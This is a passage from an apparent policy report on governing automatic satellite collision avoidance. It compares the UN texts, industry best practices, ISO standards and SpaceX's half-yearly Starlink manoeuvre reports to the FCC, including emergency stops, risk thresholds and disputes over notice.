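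The study contains no clause on emergency stops, authority limits or reports, but its example is useful for comparing them:

- An emergency stop would have prevented the collision only if somebody had noticed the faulty data before the burn.
- An authority limit could have worked without anyone noticing, for example a ban on any burn whose new path had not passed a screening by separate software with its own data.
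- A post-manoeuvre report would probably have come too late for the other satellite if the collision followed quickly. The records behind it would still have helped a tribunal.

The limit on authority would be the most useful measure in the chosen accident, but it receives the least attention in the IISL and SpaceOps proposals.

Bratu and Azcárate Ortega instead recommend ways of making rules. One is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a regulator relaxes some requirements so that a company can test a new technology. The United Kingdom funded one in 2024 for spacecraft that approach other spacecraft. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega suggest testing autonomous traffic management systems in the same way. A regulator could use such a trial to test whether a stop command works and how long it takes. They also recommend setting dates in the rules for evaluation and revision, arguing that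 regulators cannot know all the risks in advance.

Dozens of states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration is not legally binding and was not written for space. It recommends safeguards against failure, including the ability to respond when a deployed system shows unintended behaviour, for example by disengaging or deactivating it. The similarity to the IISL clause suggests that states might accept such language in a civil text too. Like that clause, the declaration does not explain what a system should do once someone has switched it off.

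### Slow talks, vague texts and military satellites

The most common objection to working through the UN is that it takes too long. The sustainability guidelines took nine years from the start of the working group to adoption. The expert group has until 2028 and will produce only recommendations. Holger Krag of the European Space Agency told the April symposium that the number of satellites launched each year, long steady at about 100, now exceeds 2,000. Practices for automatic avoidance may be settled before COPUOS has a text.

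The IISL working group replies that the outcome has to be right for many years and that short-term solutions would serve the world badly. That is a good reason to negotiate a treaty or broad principles carefully, but it is less convincing for a rule on how fast a stop command must work, which engineers could revise every few years. The working group's better argument is that states can put requirements for AI into national licences now, and COPUOS can use those requirements as a model later. The disposal rule developed partly in this way, since it appeared in FCC licences before the UN adopted its debris guidelines. But national rules bind only some of the satellites in an orbit. If one country requires an emergency stop and another does not, an operator who asks a neighbour to stop manoeuvring may find that the neighbour cannot.

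Revising the sustainability guidelines would be a shorter route for COPUOS than setting up a new working group on AI. The preamble allows any member state to propose revisions, so a state could propose adding a paragraph on automatic manoeuvres to Guideline B.4. This would still need consensus, but delegates would be discussing collision avoidance, which they already accept as the committee's business. A discussion of AI in general would bring in weapons, privacy and export controls. Graham and colleagues expect little regulation of AI in space, partly because they think the international space law community will concentrate on debris and traffic management for the near future. But autonomous manoeuvres fall within traffic management, so rules for them could benefit from that focus.

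A second objection is that texts written by consensus are too vague to change anything. Graham and colleagues concede that non-binding guidelines may give too little protection and are difficult to enforce, so they want national law to follow. The debris guidelines are the usual counterexample, because they pointed regulators to the space agencies' 25-year figure. Guideline A.2 of the sustainability guidelines likewise directs states to technical standards and the agencies' debris committee. At the April symposium, P. J. Blount of Durham University argued that technical guidelines both implement and create legal norms, and that lawyers need to understand better how such guidelines acquire some of the force of obligations.

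This reply depends on somebody having written the technical document, as somebody already had for debris in 2007. For autonomous manoeuvres, none of the three proposals contains a number, test or deadline that a regulator could copy into a licence, or refers to a document that does. Vagueness is therefore a more serious problem here than it was for debris, and asking COPUOS for a firmer general principle would not solve it.

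The third objection, that military satellites fall outside the rules, is formally wrong for the sustainability guidelines but has merit in practice. The guidelines are relevant to governmental as well as private activities, and their preamble states that defence interests should be compatible with keeping space open for peaceful use. However, all exchange of information is voluntary, so a state can decline to share the orbits of its military satellites, and licences mostly bind companies, not armed forces.

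The UN also splits the work between COPUOS, which deals with peaceful uses of space, and other forums, which deal with space security. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega found that the security forums had not explicitly addressed AI by June 2025. The General Assembly excluded the military from its first two resolutions on AI in 2024, although it adopted a separate one on military AI that December. The EU's draft code covered both civil and military operations and failed, though complaints about the process make it hard to say how much the military part contributed. The 2023 declaration does cover armed forces, but it concerns how each state controls its own systems, so a state could follow it fully and still move a military satellite without telling anybody.

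A civil guideline can still be useful under these conditions if its drafters do not assume that every satellite takes part. Commercial operators already share orbits with objects whose owners publish no ephemeris, and they rely on ground tracking to avoid them. A rule for the operators' software would have to cover cases where the other object may move without warning and there is nobody to contact.

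## Industry best practices for satellites that avoid collisions automatically

Satellite operators have written two voluntary texts with figures that an engineer could put into collision-avoidance software. The UN guidelines and the academic proposals contain no such figures. One text comes from the Space Safety Coalition, a group of satellite companies, suppliers and associations. The other comes from four operators of large constellations, working through the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), an engineering society. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has since published one standard on the subject and drafted a second, and both use an extended version of the Coalition's classes of spacecraft.

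### Who signed what

The Space Safety Coalition's *Best Practices for the Sustainability of Space Operations* (version 2.38, 2024) covers topics from launch contracts to cybersecurity. Its most relevant part is the rules of the road, added in April 2023, which set out which of two satellites moves by default in a close approach. SpaceNews reported at the time that governments' interest in binding rules had prompted the Coalition's rules. Dan Oltrogge, the Coalition's founder, said that officials who do not fly satellites lack insight into what would work commercially, so the Coalition based its rules on how commercial operators already coordinate.

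At its release, 27 organisations had endorsed the new version, compared with 60 for the old one. By May 2024 the list had grown to 42. Fewer than half of them describe themselves as commercial satellite operators, and many of the others are tracking companies, consultants and manufacturers. Iridium, Planet, SES and Intelsat are on the list, but SpaceX, Amazon and Eutelsat are not.

Those three companies signed AIAA's *Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators*, as did Iridium, the only company on both lists. The first edition dates from 2022, and AIAA (2026) announced the third on 18 May. SpaceX, which has the most experience of automatic avoidance, has endorsed only the text that lacks a table of which satellite should move. The Coalition's table would make SpaceX's satellites move in most conjunctions with other companies' satellites. That may be why SpaceX did not sign the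 Coalition's text, but neither list includes reasons.

Neither text is binding. The Coalition's endorsers undertake to "promote and strive to implement" the practices, and its glossary defines "should" as advisable but not mandatory. AIAA's signatories say they have adopted the practices or plan to, and that some are still aspirational. The signatories do not say which company has adopted which practice, and neither text provides for checks on whether companies follow them.

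### Who moves

The Space Safety Coalition sorts spacecraft into five classes, from least to most capable:

- Non-manoeuvrable spacecraft cannot change their orbits enough to affect safety.
- Minimally manoeuvrable spacecraft can shift their orbits only slightly, for example with weak thrusters or by turning to increase drag.
- Manually manoeuvrable spacecraft can change course easily and at short notice.
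- Spacecraft with automated collision avoidance decide to move "without human confirmation or intervention".
- Crewed spacecraft come last, and the Coalition presumes that they can manoeuvre.

The fourth class covers autonomous manoeuvres, so a satellite belongs in the third if an engineer approves its burns. In a conjunction between spacecraft of different classes, the one in the more capable class moves by default.

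| More capable spacecraft | If the other is in a lower class | If both are in this class |
|---|---|---|
| Non-manoeuvrable | Does not arise | Neither can move |
| Minimally manoeuvrable | It moves | A satellite travelling to or from its mission orbit moves; otherwise the operators decide together |
| Manually manoeuvrable | It moves | Same as above |
| Automated | It moves | The operators follow an agreement made in advance |
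| Crewed | It moves, unless the operators have arranged otherwise | The operators discuss who moves |

The default rules are based partly on maritime practice, in which small boats give way to large ships that cannot turn quickly. But Oltrogge noted that a ship's turn is easy to see, while other operators may not learn promptly that a satellite has moved. The defaults apply only where operators have not agreed otherwise, and an operator can choose its own approach when both satellites are its own.

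The table simplifies programming because the software needs only the other satellite's class. However, operators declare their own class, and an operator that declares its satellites automated is responsible for every conjunction with a manually steered satellite and uses its own fuel to avoid collisions. The table also has no default for two automated satellites. If their owners have no agreement, both satellites might move, or neither might. Luna and colleagues feared a round of counter-manoeuvres in this situation, which will become more common as more constellations automate.

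When a crewed spacecraft and an uncrewed satellite might collide, the crewed spacecraft normally moves, because its operators prefer to keep control when lives are at stake. Other satellites should stay well clear of it whenever feasible. Once both operators have acknowledged a high-risk conjunction, the uncrewed satellite should move only if they have negotiated the manoeuvre or have a prior agreement, such as the one between NASA and SpaceX. This is the clearest authority limit in the text, because it prevents software from acting alone when it would otherwise be most likely to act. A satellite cannot observe the operators' acknowledgement, so somebody has to tell the software when the limit applies.

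Under a further rule, if an operator in a high-risk conjunction between a crewed and an uncrewed spacecraft repeatedly fails to reach the other operator, it should carry out an avoidance manoeuvre that meets its own risk limit or the other operator's, if known, whichever is stricter. The rule does not set a number of attempts or a deadline. If the link between the two control rooms has failed, both operators could follow the rule correctly and both move. The rule also does not cover conjunctions between two uncrewed satellites. If these are in different classes, the table still provides a default, but there is no default for two manually steered satellites in their mission orbits when one operator does not answer.

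AIAA's guide has no classes and no rule for silence. Its default covers satellites in transit to or from their working orbits, but the wording varies between sections. In the parts on design and disposal, the satellite in transit is normally responsible for avoiding others. In the part on early operations, the rule does not designate who moves and only gives one operator "greater say" in the choice. That is presumably the operator already on station, since the aim is to spare satellites that are performing their mission. The guide adds that a heavily automated operator may prefer to move its own satellite. People can settle this by phone, but software must be programmed beforehand with the version that applies.

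ISO took up the classes in ISO 23705, *Space systems — Identifying, evaluating and avoiding collisions between orbiting objects*, published in June 2026. The standard has six classes because it distinguishes automation on the ground from automation on board. The distinction matters because, according to the definition of the on-board class, other people can only infer the satellite's decision from simulation or from their understanding of the system. With ground automation, a computer on Earth has the planned burn before the satellite does, so an operator can share it with others.

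The companion standard, ISO 9490, covers space traffic coordination. ISO circulated its third committee draft, *Space systems — Space Traffic Coordination* (2025), in January 2025, and later versions may differ. In that draft, a satellite with on-board automation gives way to one automated from the ground. Satellites that can manoeuvre should stay at least 10 kilometres from space stations, and if they do not, the station's operator chooses which craft moves. The draft adds that large constellations should give way, and that private satellites should give way to public ones in the same class. It does not rank these additions against the table. If an automated science satellite meets a manually steered satellite from a constellation of 200, the table requires the science satellite to move, while the constellation rule requires the other to move.

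Oltrogge is also a listed contact for the ISO 9490 draft, so the similarity between the Coalition's text and the standards is not independent support for the rules. It does show how quickly an industry text can reach a standards body, since the rules of the road were less than two years old when ISO circulated its draft.

### When to move, and how far

Both industry texts set the threshold at a collision probability of 1 in 10,000. The Space Safety Coalition applies it to satellites whose orbits reach above 400 kilometres, and adds a second trigger in geostationary orbit, a predicted miss of less than 5 kilometres. AIAA's guide applies the threshold at the last moment the operator can commit to a burn, and calls it an industry-accepted balance between the need to act and tolerable false alarms. SpaceX uses a stricter threshold. ISO 23705 requires operators to act above a threshold specified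 by their "approving agent", a term it does not define. The agent could be a regulator, in which case the standard supports a licence condition, or the operator's own management, in which case the operator sets its own limit.

The Coalition gives two targets for the risk that remains after a burn. Clause 7a says an operator that moves a satellite should bring the probability below 1 in 100,000. Clause 8k says the target should be "reduced by a factor of at least 1.5 orders of magnitude", which means dividing by about 32, but it does not give a starting point. Measured from the threshold, the target is about 1 in 316,000, which is stricter than clause 7a. Measured from the risk of the conjunction itself, the target varies. In the earlier example of two satellites with a Pc of 1 in 2,500, it would be about 1 in 79,000, and a burn that only just met it would not meet clause 7a.

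If the position error in that example stays the same, the satellites would have to miss each other by about 620 metres to meet clause 7a and by about 690 metres to meet the strict reading of clause 8k. An engineer can choose the larger figure, but an automatic system needs one target, and so does an investigator who later checks whether its burn was big enough.

AIAA's guide avoids the ambiguity by measuring the 1.5 orders of magnitude from the threshold and giving the result, 3 in a million or lower. The reduction is this large because risk accumulates over many conjunctions, and earlier studies indicated that reductions of this size prevent appreciable build-up for most satellites. ISO 23705 recommends reducing the risk to a tenth of the threshold or lower, which matches clause 7a if the threshold is 1 in 10,000.

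These targets apply only to conjunctions in which the operator moves. Astroscale endorsed the Coalition's text, but in a statement published by SpaceWatch.Global it called risk limits for single satellites insufficient and asked for limits on the risk of a whole system. The operator of a constellation with 1,000 conjunctions a year, each with a collision probability just below 1 in 10,000, could ignore all of them without departing from either text, yet the chance of at least one collision would be nearly 10 per cent. A rule for large automated fleets could therefore include an annual risk limit as well as a threshold for each conjunction. Software could enforce the annual limit by lowering the threshold as the year's risk accumulates.

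AIAA's guide also recommends that operators consider a lower threshold of 1 in 100,000, or a more cautious estimate, if a collision would probably create more than 50 fragments. Two intact satellites colliding at orbital speed would probably create far more. Taken literally, the advice would therefore cover most conjunctions between working satellites, though it is only something to consider.

The cautious estimate that the guide suggests is the maximum probability method. The operator ignores the stated position error and asks how high Pc could be for any size of error. With the short formula from the start, the answer depends only on the combined radius R and the predicted miss distance d:

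maximum Pc = R² / (e × d²), where e ≈ 2.718

For the two satellites in the example, this gives about 1 in 2,400. Poor tracking can then no longer produce a misleadingly low Pc, but satellites make many more burns. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, satellites of this size would move for every predicted miss under about 600 metres, however good the tracking. Under the guide's normal procedure, operators apply the threshold only after checking that the data are good enough to act on. The guide does not provide a default for software that finds the data inadequate, so an engineer has to decide whether the software should move the satellite, wait or call a person.

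AIAA's guide recommends that a satellite's path after an avoidance burn contain no high-risk conjunction that the operator could not later avoid. Operators typically check the 48 hours after the original close approach. An operator may accept a new conjunction if it is willing to move again. Before the burn, it should submit an ephemeris that includes the manoeuvre for screening. An operator that screens the path itself should be more cautious, because it has less complete information about other satellites. This caution is most important for a satellite that decides on board, since it relies on the data its operator last sent up. ISO 23705 has a similar requirement, but the approving agent chooses the period to check.

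### What operators tell each other

Under the Space Safety Coalition's text, operators should tell everyone involved in a conjunction how they interpret the rules of the road, which manoeuvres they plan and which they have carried out. They should do this even when the other satellite cannot move. Notice of a completed manoeuvre resembles a post-manoeuvre report, and the operator's interpretation of the rules partly explains why it manoeuvred. However, the notice goes to other operators rather than a regulator and has no deadline or list of contents. The operator would not have to disclose the collision probability that triggered the burn or whether software made the decision.

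Both texts rely on ephemerides that include planned manoeuvres. The Coalition's text recommends that these cover at least four days in low orbit and seven in geostationary orbit, and that operators know their satellites' positions within 500 metres, both now and 48 hours ahead. It does not set a frequency for updates. AIAA's guide recommends a new ephemeris at least three times a day in low orbit and another whenever the intended path changes, though an earlier passage gives a looser figure of every 12 hours or faster. The update after a change of path is more important for autonomous manoeuvres, because a satellite that changes its planned path just after a scheduled upload would otherwise leave operators of nearby satellites with the wrong path for up to eight hours.

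Other operators also need to predict what the software will do. The Coalition recommends that operators of automated satellites publish peer-reviewed information on how the system works and coordinate with other operators to make sure that the manoeuvres remove the risk. AIAA's guide suggests that operators be prepared to share information about autonomous systems under non-disclosure agreements. An appendix lists questions for two operators to discuss when they resolve a conjunction, including whether software plans and executes their manoeuvres, what threshold they use and how long before the encounter they decide.

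Confidential sharing may produce more detail, since a company can describe its algorithm to an operator of nearby satellites without revealing it to competitors. But it helps only the companies that sign an agreement. A new operator would have to negotiate one with each constellation in its path, and a regulator or tribunal might see nothing. Peer review would let outsiders look for mistakes in the design, though the published account could lack detail because the Coalition also wants exchanges to respect proprietary information.

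AIAA's guide advises operators to share, before launch, any details of a satellite's route to its final orbit that others could discover afterwards. The timing and size of avoidance burns are partly visible from the ground, so other operators can eventually estimate a constellation's threshold for manoeuvring. On the same principle, its operator could publish that threshold and the usual timing of its burns while keeping the algorithm confidential.

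The ISO 9490 draft has stricter provisions on sharing information than either industry text. Operators of automated satellites "shall" provide status updates on the autonomous system. A note adds that they should publish how the system works, share avoidance plans at least 12 hours before the burn and verify that completed burns reduced the risk as intended. The draft also sets deadlines for notices.

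| Event | Low orbit | Geostationary orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Planned or modified manoeuvre | At least 1 hour before | At least 6 hours before |
| Aborted or failed manoeuvre | Within 1 hour of the operator learning of it | Same |
| New ephemeris after a manoeuvre | Within 3 hours | Within 12 hours |
| Failure of manoeuvre or attitude control | Within 2 hours of the operator learning of it | Same |

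The two figures for advance notice in low orbit, 12 hours and one hour, reflect a conflict between giving neighbours time to react and basing the decision on recent tracking data. With early notice, the operator has to decide on older data, and some of the burns will turn out to be unnecessary. According to ISO 23705, an avoidance burn typically has to take place at least half an orbit before the encounter, or about 45 minutes in low orbit. If an operator gives one hour's notice and the new path leads close to a third satellite half an orbit after the burn, the third satellite would have to fire its thrusters at about the same time as the first. Its operator would have about one hour to screen the path, plan a burn and upload it. Connected software could do this in time, but an engineer woken by a phone call might not.

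ISO 23705 is less demanding. It requires operators to coordinate avoidance manoeuvres with all known operators of active satellites that may be involved. They should also communicate their interpretation of the rules and their plans "at least once". Operators of neighbouring constellations can do this by exchanging their procedures at the start. This is practical for two fleets whose satellites constantly pass near each other, but each operator would learn only the other's general method, not the details of a particular manoeuvre.

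Neither the Coalition nor AIAA measures compliance, but the screening service that collects ephemerides could, because it has the arrival time of each file. The ISO 9490 draft includes material on monitoring uploads. The US Office of Space Commerce's *OSC Seeks Comment on Draft ISO Space Traffic Coordination Standard* presents standards on data sharing as essential to TraCSS, the government's new traffic coordination system. Such a system could publish how many operators meet a three-times-a-day guideline, much as ESA does for disposal.

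### Stopping the software

Neither the Space Safety Coalition's guidance nor AIAA's guide defines an emergency stop or covers how an operator should halt its own automation, how fast the halt should work or what the satellite should do next. None of the headings in ISO 23705 covers these points either. The Coalition recommends encryption and other security so that operators keep control of their satellites, but these measures protect against intruders. It also advises operators to coordinate to make sure automated burns work, which implies that somebody is watching but not that they can intervene.

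Some existing clauses would cause trouble after an operator halted the software. Under the Coalition's table, an automated satellite moves for a manually steered one. If the operator halts the automation but can still command burns, the satellite arguably becomes a manual one, and the two operators have to agree which satellite moves instead of relying on that default. If the operator cannot command burns quickly, the satellite is in effect non-manoeuvrable and the other one has to move. Under ISO 23705, a satellite's class can change, for example when its control system degrades or fails. A deliberate halt would affect neighbouring satellites in the same way, so their operators would need to know about it at once.

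AIAA's guide comes closest to requiring operators to tell other operators when a satellite can't avoid collisions. It says operators should update their screening service whenever a satellite's ability to produce an ephemeris or avoid collisions changes. They should also correct the public record if an anomaly affects the satellite's ability to move, so that others know they must move instead. A guideline on emergency stops could reuse this clause and add a deadline. The two hours that the ISO 9490 draft allows after a control failure would be too long in a crowded orbit, because a satellite there completes more than one revolution in that time.

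Stopping the software is also difficult when the operator has already announced a burn. AIAA's guide recommends carrying out a planned manoeuvre if the risk is still above the threshold when the operator has to commit, partly because others "will have planned accordingly". If a halt cancels the burn after the new ephemeris has gone out, other operators will be screening against a path that the satellite never takes. A safe stop command therefore has to specify what happens to burns already in the queue. It could let an announced burn proceed and block later ones, or cancel everything and issue a corrected ephemeris immediately. The first option is safer if the software is working properly, and the second is safer if the software is the reason for the halt.

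The two industry texts also don't require a contact who can order the halt. Unlike them, the ISO 9490 draft requires operators to answer emergency requests within one hour at any time of day, but the answer can be automated and need only acknowledge that a response is on its way. An operator could therefore meet the requirement when nobody with authority over the software was available.

### Are guidelines better than static regulations?

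The introduction to AIAA's guide argues that best practices for new systems are "generally more effective than unbending and static regulations". According to the guide, technology changes fast, so regulations become outdated and can lock in old equipment, while best practices can evolve. It adds that operators have their own reasons to keep their orbits safe. The guide cites no evidence, and three of its four signatories, Amazon, Eutelsat and SpaceX, are companies that stricter rules would constrain most, if only because of the size of their fleets.

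The record on speed partly supports the claim. AIAA's signatories have produced three editions in four years. More formal consensus takes longer. ISO's *Space systems* (2025) dates the start of work on ISO 9490 to October 2021, and *Space systems — Space Traffic Coordination (STC)* (2026) lists it at the final draft stage in July 2026. But voluntary texts can also become static if their authors have no reason to revise them. The clearest case of an outdated limit in space, the 25-year disposal period, was itself a voluntary guideline. The space agencies kept it in their 2021 edition, and the FCC abandoned it the following year.

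The comparison is also loaded, because few people would defend an "unbending and static" rule. The FCC's disposal limit lets operators choose the method, so it does not lock in any equipment. A regulation on autonomous manoeuvres could similarly set a maximum time for a stop command to take effect and leave thresholds and update rates to the industry texts.

Operators have a stronger self-interest in avoiding collisions than they had in disposing of satellites, since an operator that ignores a conjunction may lose its own satellite. This is a good reason to expect them to follow the advice on thresholds voluntarily, and SpaceX goes beyond it. Notices, published explanations and round-the-clock contacts, however, mostly benefit other operators. Voluntary disposal was also weakest when the operator bore the burden and others got the benefit. The fall in endorsements after the Coalition added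 its rules of the road suggests a similar problem, although some of the missing companies may just have been slow to sign.

AIAA's claim is therefore plausible for technical figures that need frequent revision. It is weakest for emergency stops, because no industry guideline covers them yet and a neighbouring operator benefits only if the other operator has one. Some endorsers of voluntary texts do not see them as a substitute for regulation. In its statement on the Coalition's text, Astroscale hoped that such practices would eventually become part of national regulations and licence requirements.

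## Starlink's automatic avoidance and its reports to the US regulator

SpaceX operates more than 9,000 Starlink satellites, most of the working satellites in orbit, and they avoid other objects automatically. Its licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) already requires it to file a public report on these manoeuvres every six months. The reports are SpaceX's own account of its system, but few other operators publish anything comparable.

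### How a Starlink satellite decides to move

In the report it filed on 1 July, SpaceX (2026) calls its collision avoidance system "onboard", which suggests that the satellite makes the decision, but the system relies on data from the ground. The US Space Force's 19th Space Defense Squadron screens predicted paths every eight hours, using radar tracking and the ephemerides that operators upload to Space-Track.org. The resulting Conjunction Data Message has to reach the satellite in time for a burn. In three cases, a Space-Track.org outage delayed the message too long, and the satellite did not reduce the risk.

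A Starlink satellite moves when the probability of collision (Pc) exceeds 3 in 10 million, which is about 330 times stricter than the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000. SpaceX also applies criteria based on the predicted miss distance, but does not specify them. In July 2022, SpaceX (2022) reported a threshold of 1 in 100,000. According to de Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, the company lowered the threshold in the six months to May 2025.

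Lowering the threshold makes the software move a satellite for wider predicted misses. The short formula for Pc gives the distances for two satellites with a combined radius of 10 metres and a position error of 200 metres. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the software moves the satellite for any predicted miss under about 450 metres. The distance rises to about 620 metres at 1 in 100,000 and about 820 metres at 3 in 10 million.

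SpaceX shares its satellites' predicted paths (ephemerides), with estimates of their error, through Space-Track. It releases new satellites at an average altitude of around 300 kilometres, where there is little traffic. It arranges temporary catalogue numbers for them before launch, so it can upload their paths within hours, once it has downloaded their positions. The report gives no figure for how often SpaceX updates the paths of satellites already in service. Because screening runs every eight hours, a path that arrives just after one cycle may go unscreened for about five orbits.

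When another company's satellite passes through an orbit that Starlink occupies, the two operators usually divide responsibility by time. The other operator deals with the conjunction well in advance, and SpaceX is responsible for the period just before closest approach. If the other satellite's burn fails or is too small, the Starlink satellite can still move. The operators don't have to call each other each time, but SpaceX says the arrangement makes it hard to count how often others manoeuvre. Outside such agreements, other satellites moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times in the half-year.

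SpaceX also has a rule that AIAA's guide lacks. If SpaceX cannot reach the other operator in a high-risk conjunction, it moves its own satellite. It can also turn off the automatic system. In a filing about a 2021 conjunction, SpaceX (2021) told the FCC that OneWeb, another operator, had asked it to do so temporarily. The half-yearly reports do not cover how long it takes to turn the system off or what a satellite does about its next conjunctions while the system is off.

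### How the duty to report entered the licence

SpaceX's duty to report dates from April 2021, when the FCC modified the Starlink licence. Viasat and other companies had argued that Starlink satellites failed too often and so raised the risk of collisions. The FCC approved the change on condition that SpaceX file half-yearly reports on its conjunctions, according to SpaceNews. When the FCC approved the first 7,500 second-generation satellites in December 2022, it also required SpaceX to report outages of the avoidance system (Via Satellite, 2022).

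The current wording is in the FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026), which approved another 7,500 satellites on 9 January. SpaceX "must" file by 1 January and 1 July each year, and the report "should" cover:

- "The number of conjunction events identified for Starlink satellites during the reporting period", how many of them led to a manoeuvre or to coordination with another operator, and any difficulties in avoiding collisions.
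- Satellites that SpaceX removed from service, or did not put into service, in order to dispose of them.
- Satellites that re-entered the atmosphere.
- Satellites that lost the ability to manoeuvre effectively after leaving their first orbit, with the causes, the remedies and the time each will remain in orbit.
- Outages of the avoidance system, including any anomaly that leaves a satellite "not achieving targeted risk mitigation via maneuver".

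SpaceX's covering letter describes the reports as "voluntary commitments" reflected in the FCC's orders. SpaceX did volunteer to report, and the FCC then made the offer binding. The 2026 order applies this more broadly by requiring SpaceX to operate in line with the commitments in its application, unless the order specifies otherwise. The company had 30 days to refuse the licence on these terms. A promise about how avoidance software behaves could therefore become enforceable without the FCC writing a rule about it.

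One of the conditions automatically bars SpaceX from launching more satellites if its failed satellites would together spend more than 100 years in orbit after failing. The ban lasts until the FCC approves a modified licence with a new debris plan. In July 2026 SpaceX reported a total of 0.81 years, all from one satellite. The conditions set no similar ban for avoidance outages, however many occur.

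The order also contains an emergency stop, but only for radio interference. If a US government system reports harmful interference, SpaceX must immediately stop the operation causing it, and in some frequency bands it must provide a contact available at all hours. The FCC could write a similar clause for automatic manoeuvres, but it would also have to decide who handles the satellite's next conjunctions.

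### What the counts show

The table gives the number of avoidance manoeuvres that SpaceX has reported for each half-year.

| Period | Avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| December 2020 to May 2021 | 2,219 |
| June to November 2021 | 3,333 |
| December 2021 to May 2022 | 6,873 |
| June to November 2022 | 13,612 |
| December 2022 to May 2023 | 25,299 |
| June to November 2023 | Fewer than 25,299 |
| December 2023 to May 2024 | Nearly 50,000 |
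| June to November 2024 | 50,666 |
| December 2024 to May 2025 | 144,404 |
| June to November 2025 | 148,696 |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 207,152 |

When the count dipped in 2023, experts cited in *Starlink close encounters decrease despite ever-growing number of satellites* expected the rise to resume, and it did. But the count is a poor measure of danger. According to Space Intel Report, SpaceX said the first figure reflected the threshold the company had set itself more than the hazards of its orbit. De Selding gave a similar warning about the jump in 2025, because SpaceX had lowered the threshold in the same period.

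In December 2022, SpaceX (2022) reported about 12 manoeuvres per satellite per year. The latest report gives rates of 36 for the first generation and 46 for the second, or about 42 across the fleet, which is 3.5 times the 2022 rate. If predicted misses are spread evenly around a satellite, the number of burns grows with the square of the distance at which the software acts. By this rough calculation, lowering the threshold from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 10 million gives about 1.7 times as many burns if the position error is 200 metres, and 3.2 times as many if it is a kilometre. The stricter threshold could therefore explain much of the increase per satellite, and more crowded orbits and the unspecified distance criteria could explain the rest.

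The objects that Starlink avoids most have also changed. In the half-year to May 2022, about a quarter of the manoeuvres were for debris from Cosmos 1408, a satellite that Russia had destroyed in a weapons test. In the latest report, the ten most-avoided objects are all satellites, including Honghu-2, an experimental Chinese one. It caused 1,143 manoeuvres in the half-year to November 2025, according to Victoria Bela of the South China Morning Post, and 1,740 in the next half-year. Unlike debris, satellites have operators who can share their paths, so better notice could help more now than it could in 2022.

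### What the reports leave out

The FCC asks SpaceX how many conjunctions it identified, but the 2022 reports and the latest one give only the number of manoeuvres. The FCC repeated the request in the same wording in January 2026.

SpaceX's latest report lists the ten objects its satellites avoided most, with the operator and number of manoeuvres for each. They include four satellites of the company Satellogic and five that belong to Chinese organisations. Together the ten account for 13,541 manoeuvres, or 6.5 per cent of the total. The report does not identify the objects avoided in the other 93.5 per cent.

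The report also lists 22 cases in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended, compared with more than 207,000 manoeuvres. SpaceX attributes 19 of these to poor predictions of the other object's path. Twelve of the 19 involved inconsistent radar tracking, five involved newly launched satellites that nobody had yet screened properly, and two involved satellites that were manoeuvring without a reliable ephemeris. The other three were the cases in which Space-Track was down. According to SpaceX, some predictions were too inconsistent to trigger a manoeuvre, so bad data sometimes leave the satellite on its existing path. AIAA's guide gives no default for that situation.

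SpaceX does not give the Pc or the miss distance in any of the 22 cases, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them was dangerous. Its reports also omit the Pc that triggered each successful manoeuvre, the size of the burn and the remaining risk. A manoeuvre on 1 December appears as part of a total the following July. Such totals may help a regulator to judge the fleet, but another operator needs a new ephemeris within hours.

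The reports can still influence licensing. The FCC's Space Bureau evaluated how the existing second-generation satellites had performed before it authorised more. SpaceX wants the FCC to require the same disclosure from every operator, including companies with foreign licences that serve US customers. It has a commercial interest in this, since its competitors can keep their failures private. But the request is fair, because without comparable figures nobody can tell whether 22 failures in half a year is a good record for a fleet of this size.

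SpaceX also complains that some operators go long periods without sharing ephemerides, and that others publish paths that are physically implausible or understate the error. It asks the FCC to evaluate the quality of ephemeris files and urges operators to "pause maneuvers if safe operations cannot be guaranteed". This is close to recommending an emergency stop, although SpaceX addresses it to operators with poor data and does not specify how a pause should work.

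### Three disputes about notice

Three incidents show why operators need more than a half-yearly total. In August 2019 the US Air Force warned that a Starlink satellite might come close to Aeolus, a wind-measuring satellite of the European Space Agency (ESA), at an altitude of about 320 kilometres. ESA contacted SpaceX, which replied that it did not plan to move the Starlink satellite. When the estimated collision risk rose to more than ten times ESA's threshold, ESA raised Aeolus's orbit by 350 metres on 2 September, half an orbit before the encounter.

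SpaceX said that the Pc was only about 1 in 50,000 at the time of the emails, and that both sides then judged a manoeuvre unnecessary. The estimate later rose to about 1 in 590, but a fault in SpaceX's paging system prevented the operator on duty from seeing the messages about it. SpaceX said that it would otherwise have coordinated with ESA. The two accounts differ little. No rule set out who should move, and staff at SpaceX and ESA could settle it only by reaching each other, so a contact who answers at any hour matters as much as a threshold for manoeuvring.

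China complained in a note to the UN Secretary-General in December 2021 that its space station, with astronauts aboard, had moved to avoid Starlink satellites on 1 July and 21 October that year. In July the Starlink satellite had descended from about 555 kilometres to about 382 and stayed there. In October, according to China, the other satellite kept manoeuvring, following an unknown strategy, which made its path hard to predict.

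The United States replied that its Space Command had not found a significant probability of collision in either case, so no emergency warning was necessary. It also said it knew of no attempt by China to contact it before sending the note. China's foreign ministry then said that Chinese authorities had emailed several times without getting a reply. A low collision probability is reassuring only if both operators know where the satellites will be, and China had complained that it could not predict the Starlink satellite's next burn in the October incident. According to its July 2022 report, SpaceX published an explanation that year of how its satellites avoid crewed space stations.

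In December 2025 SpaceX itself complained about a close approach. The Chinese company CAS Space had launched several satellites on a Kinetica 1 rocket on 10 December. Michael Nicolls, a Starlink vice-president, wrote on social media that one of them had passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite at an altitude of 560 kilometres, and that, as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with operators already in that region. CAS Space replied that it always chooses launch times that avoid known objects, and that the close approach, if it happened, came nearly 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket, when the launch mission was over.

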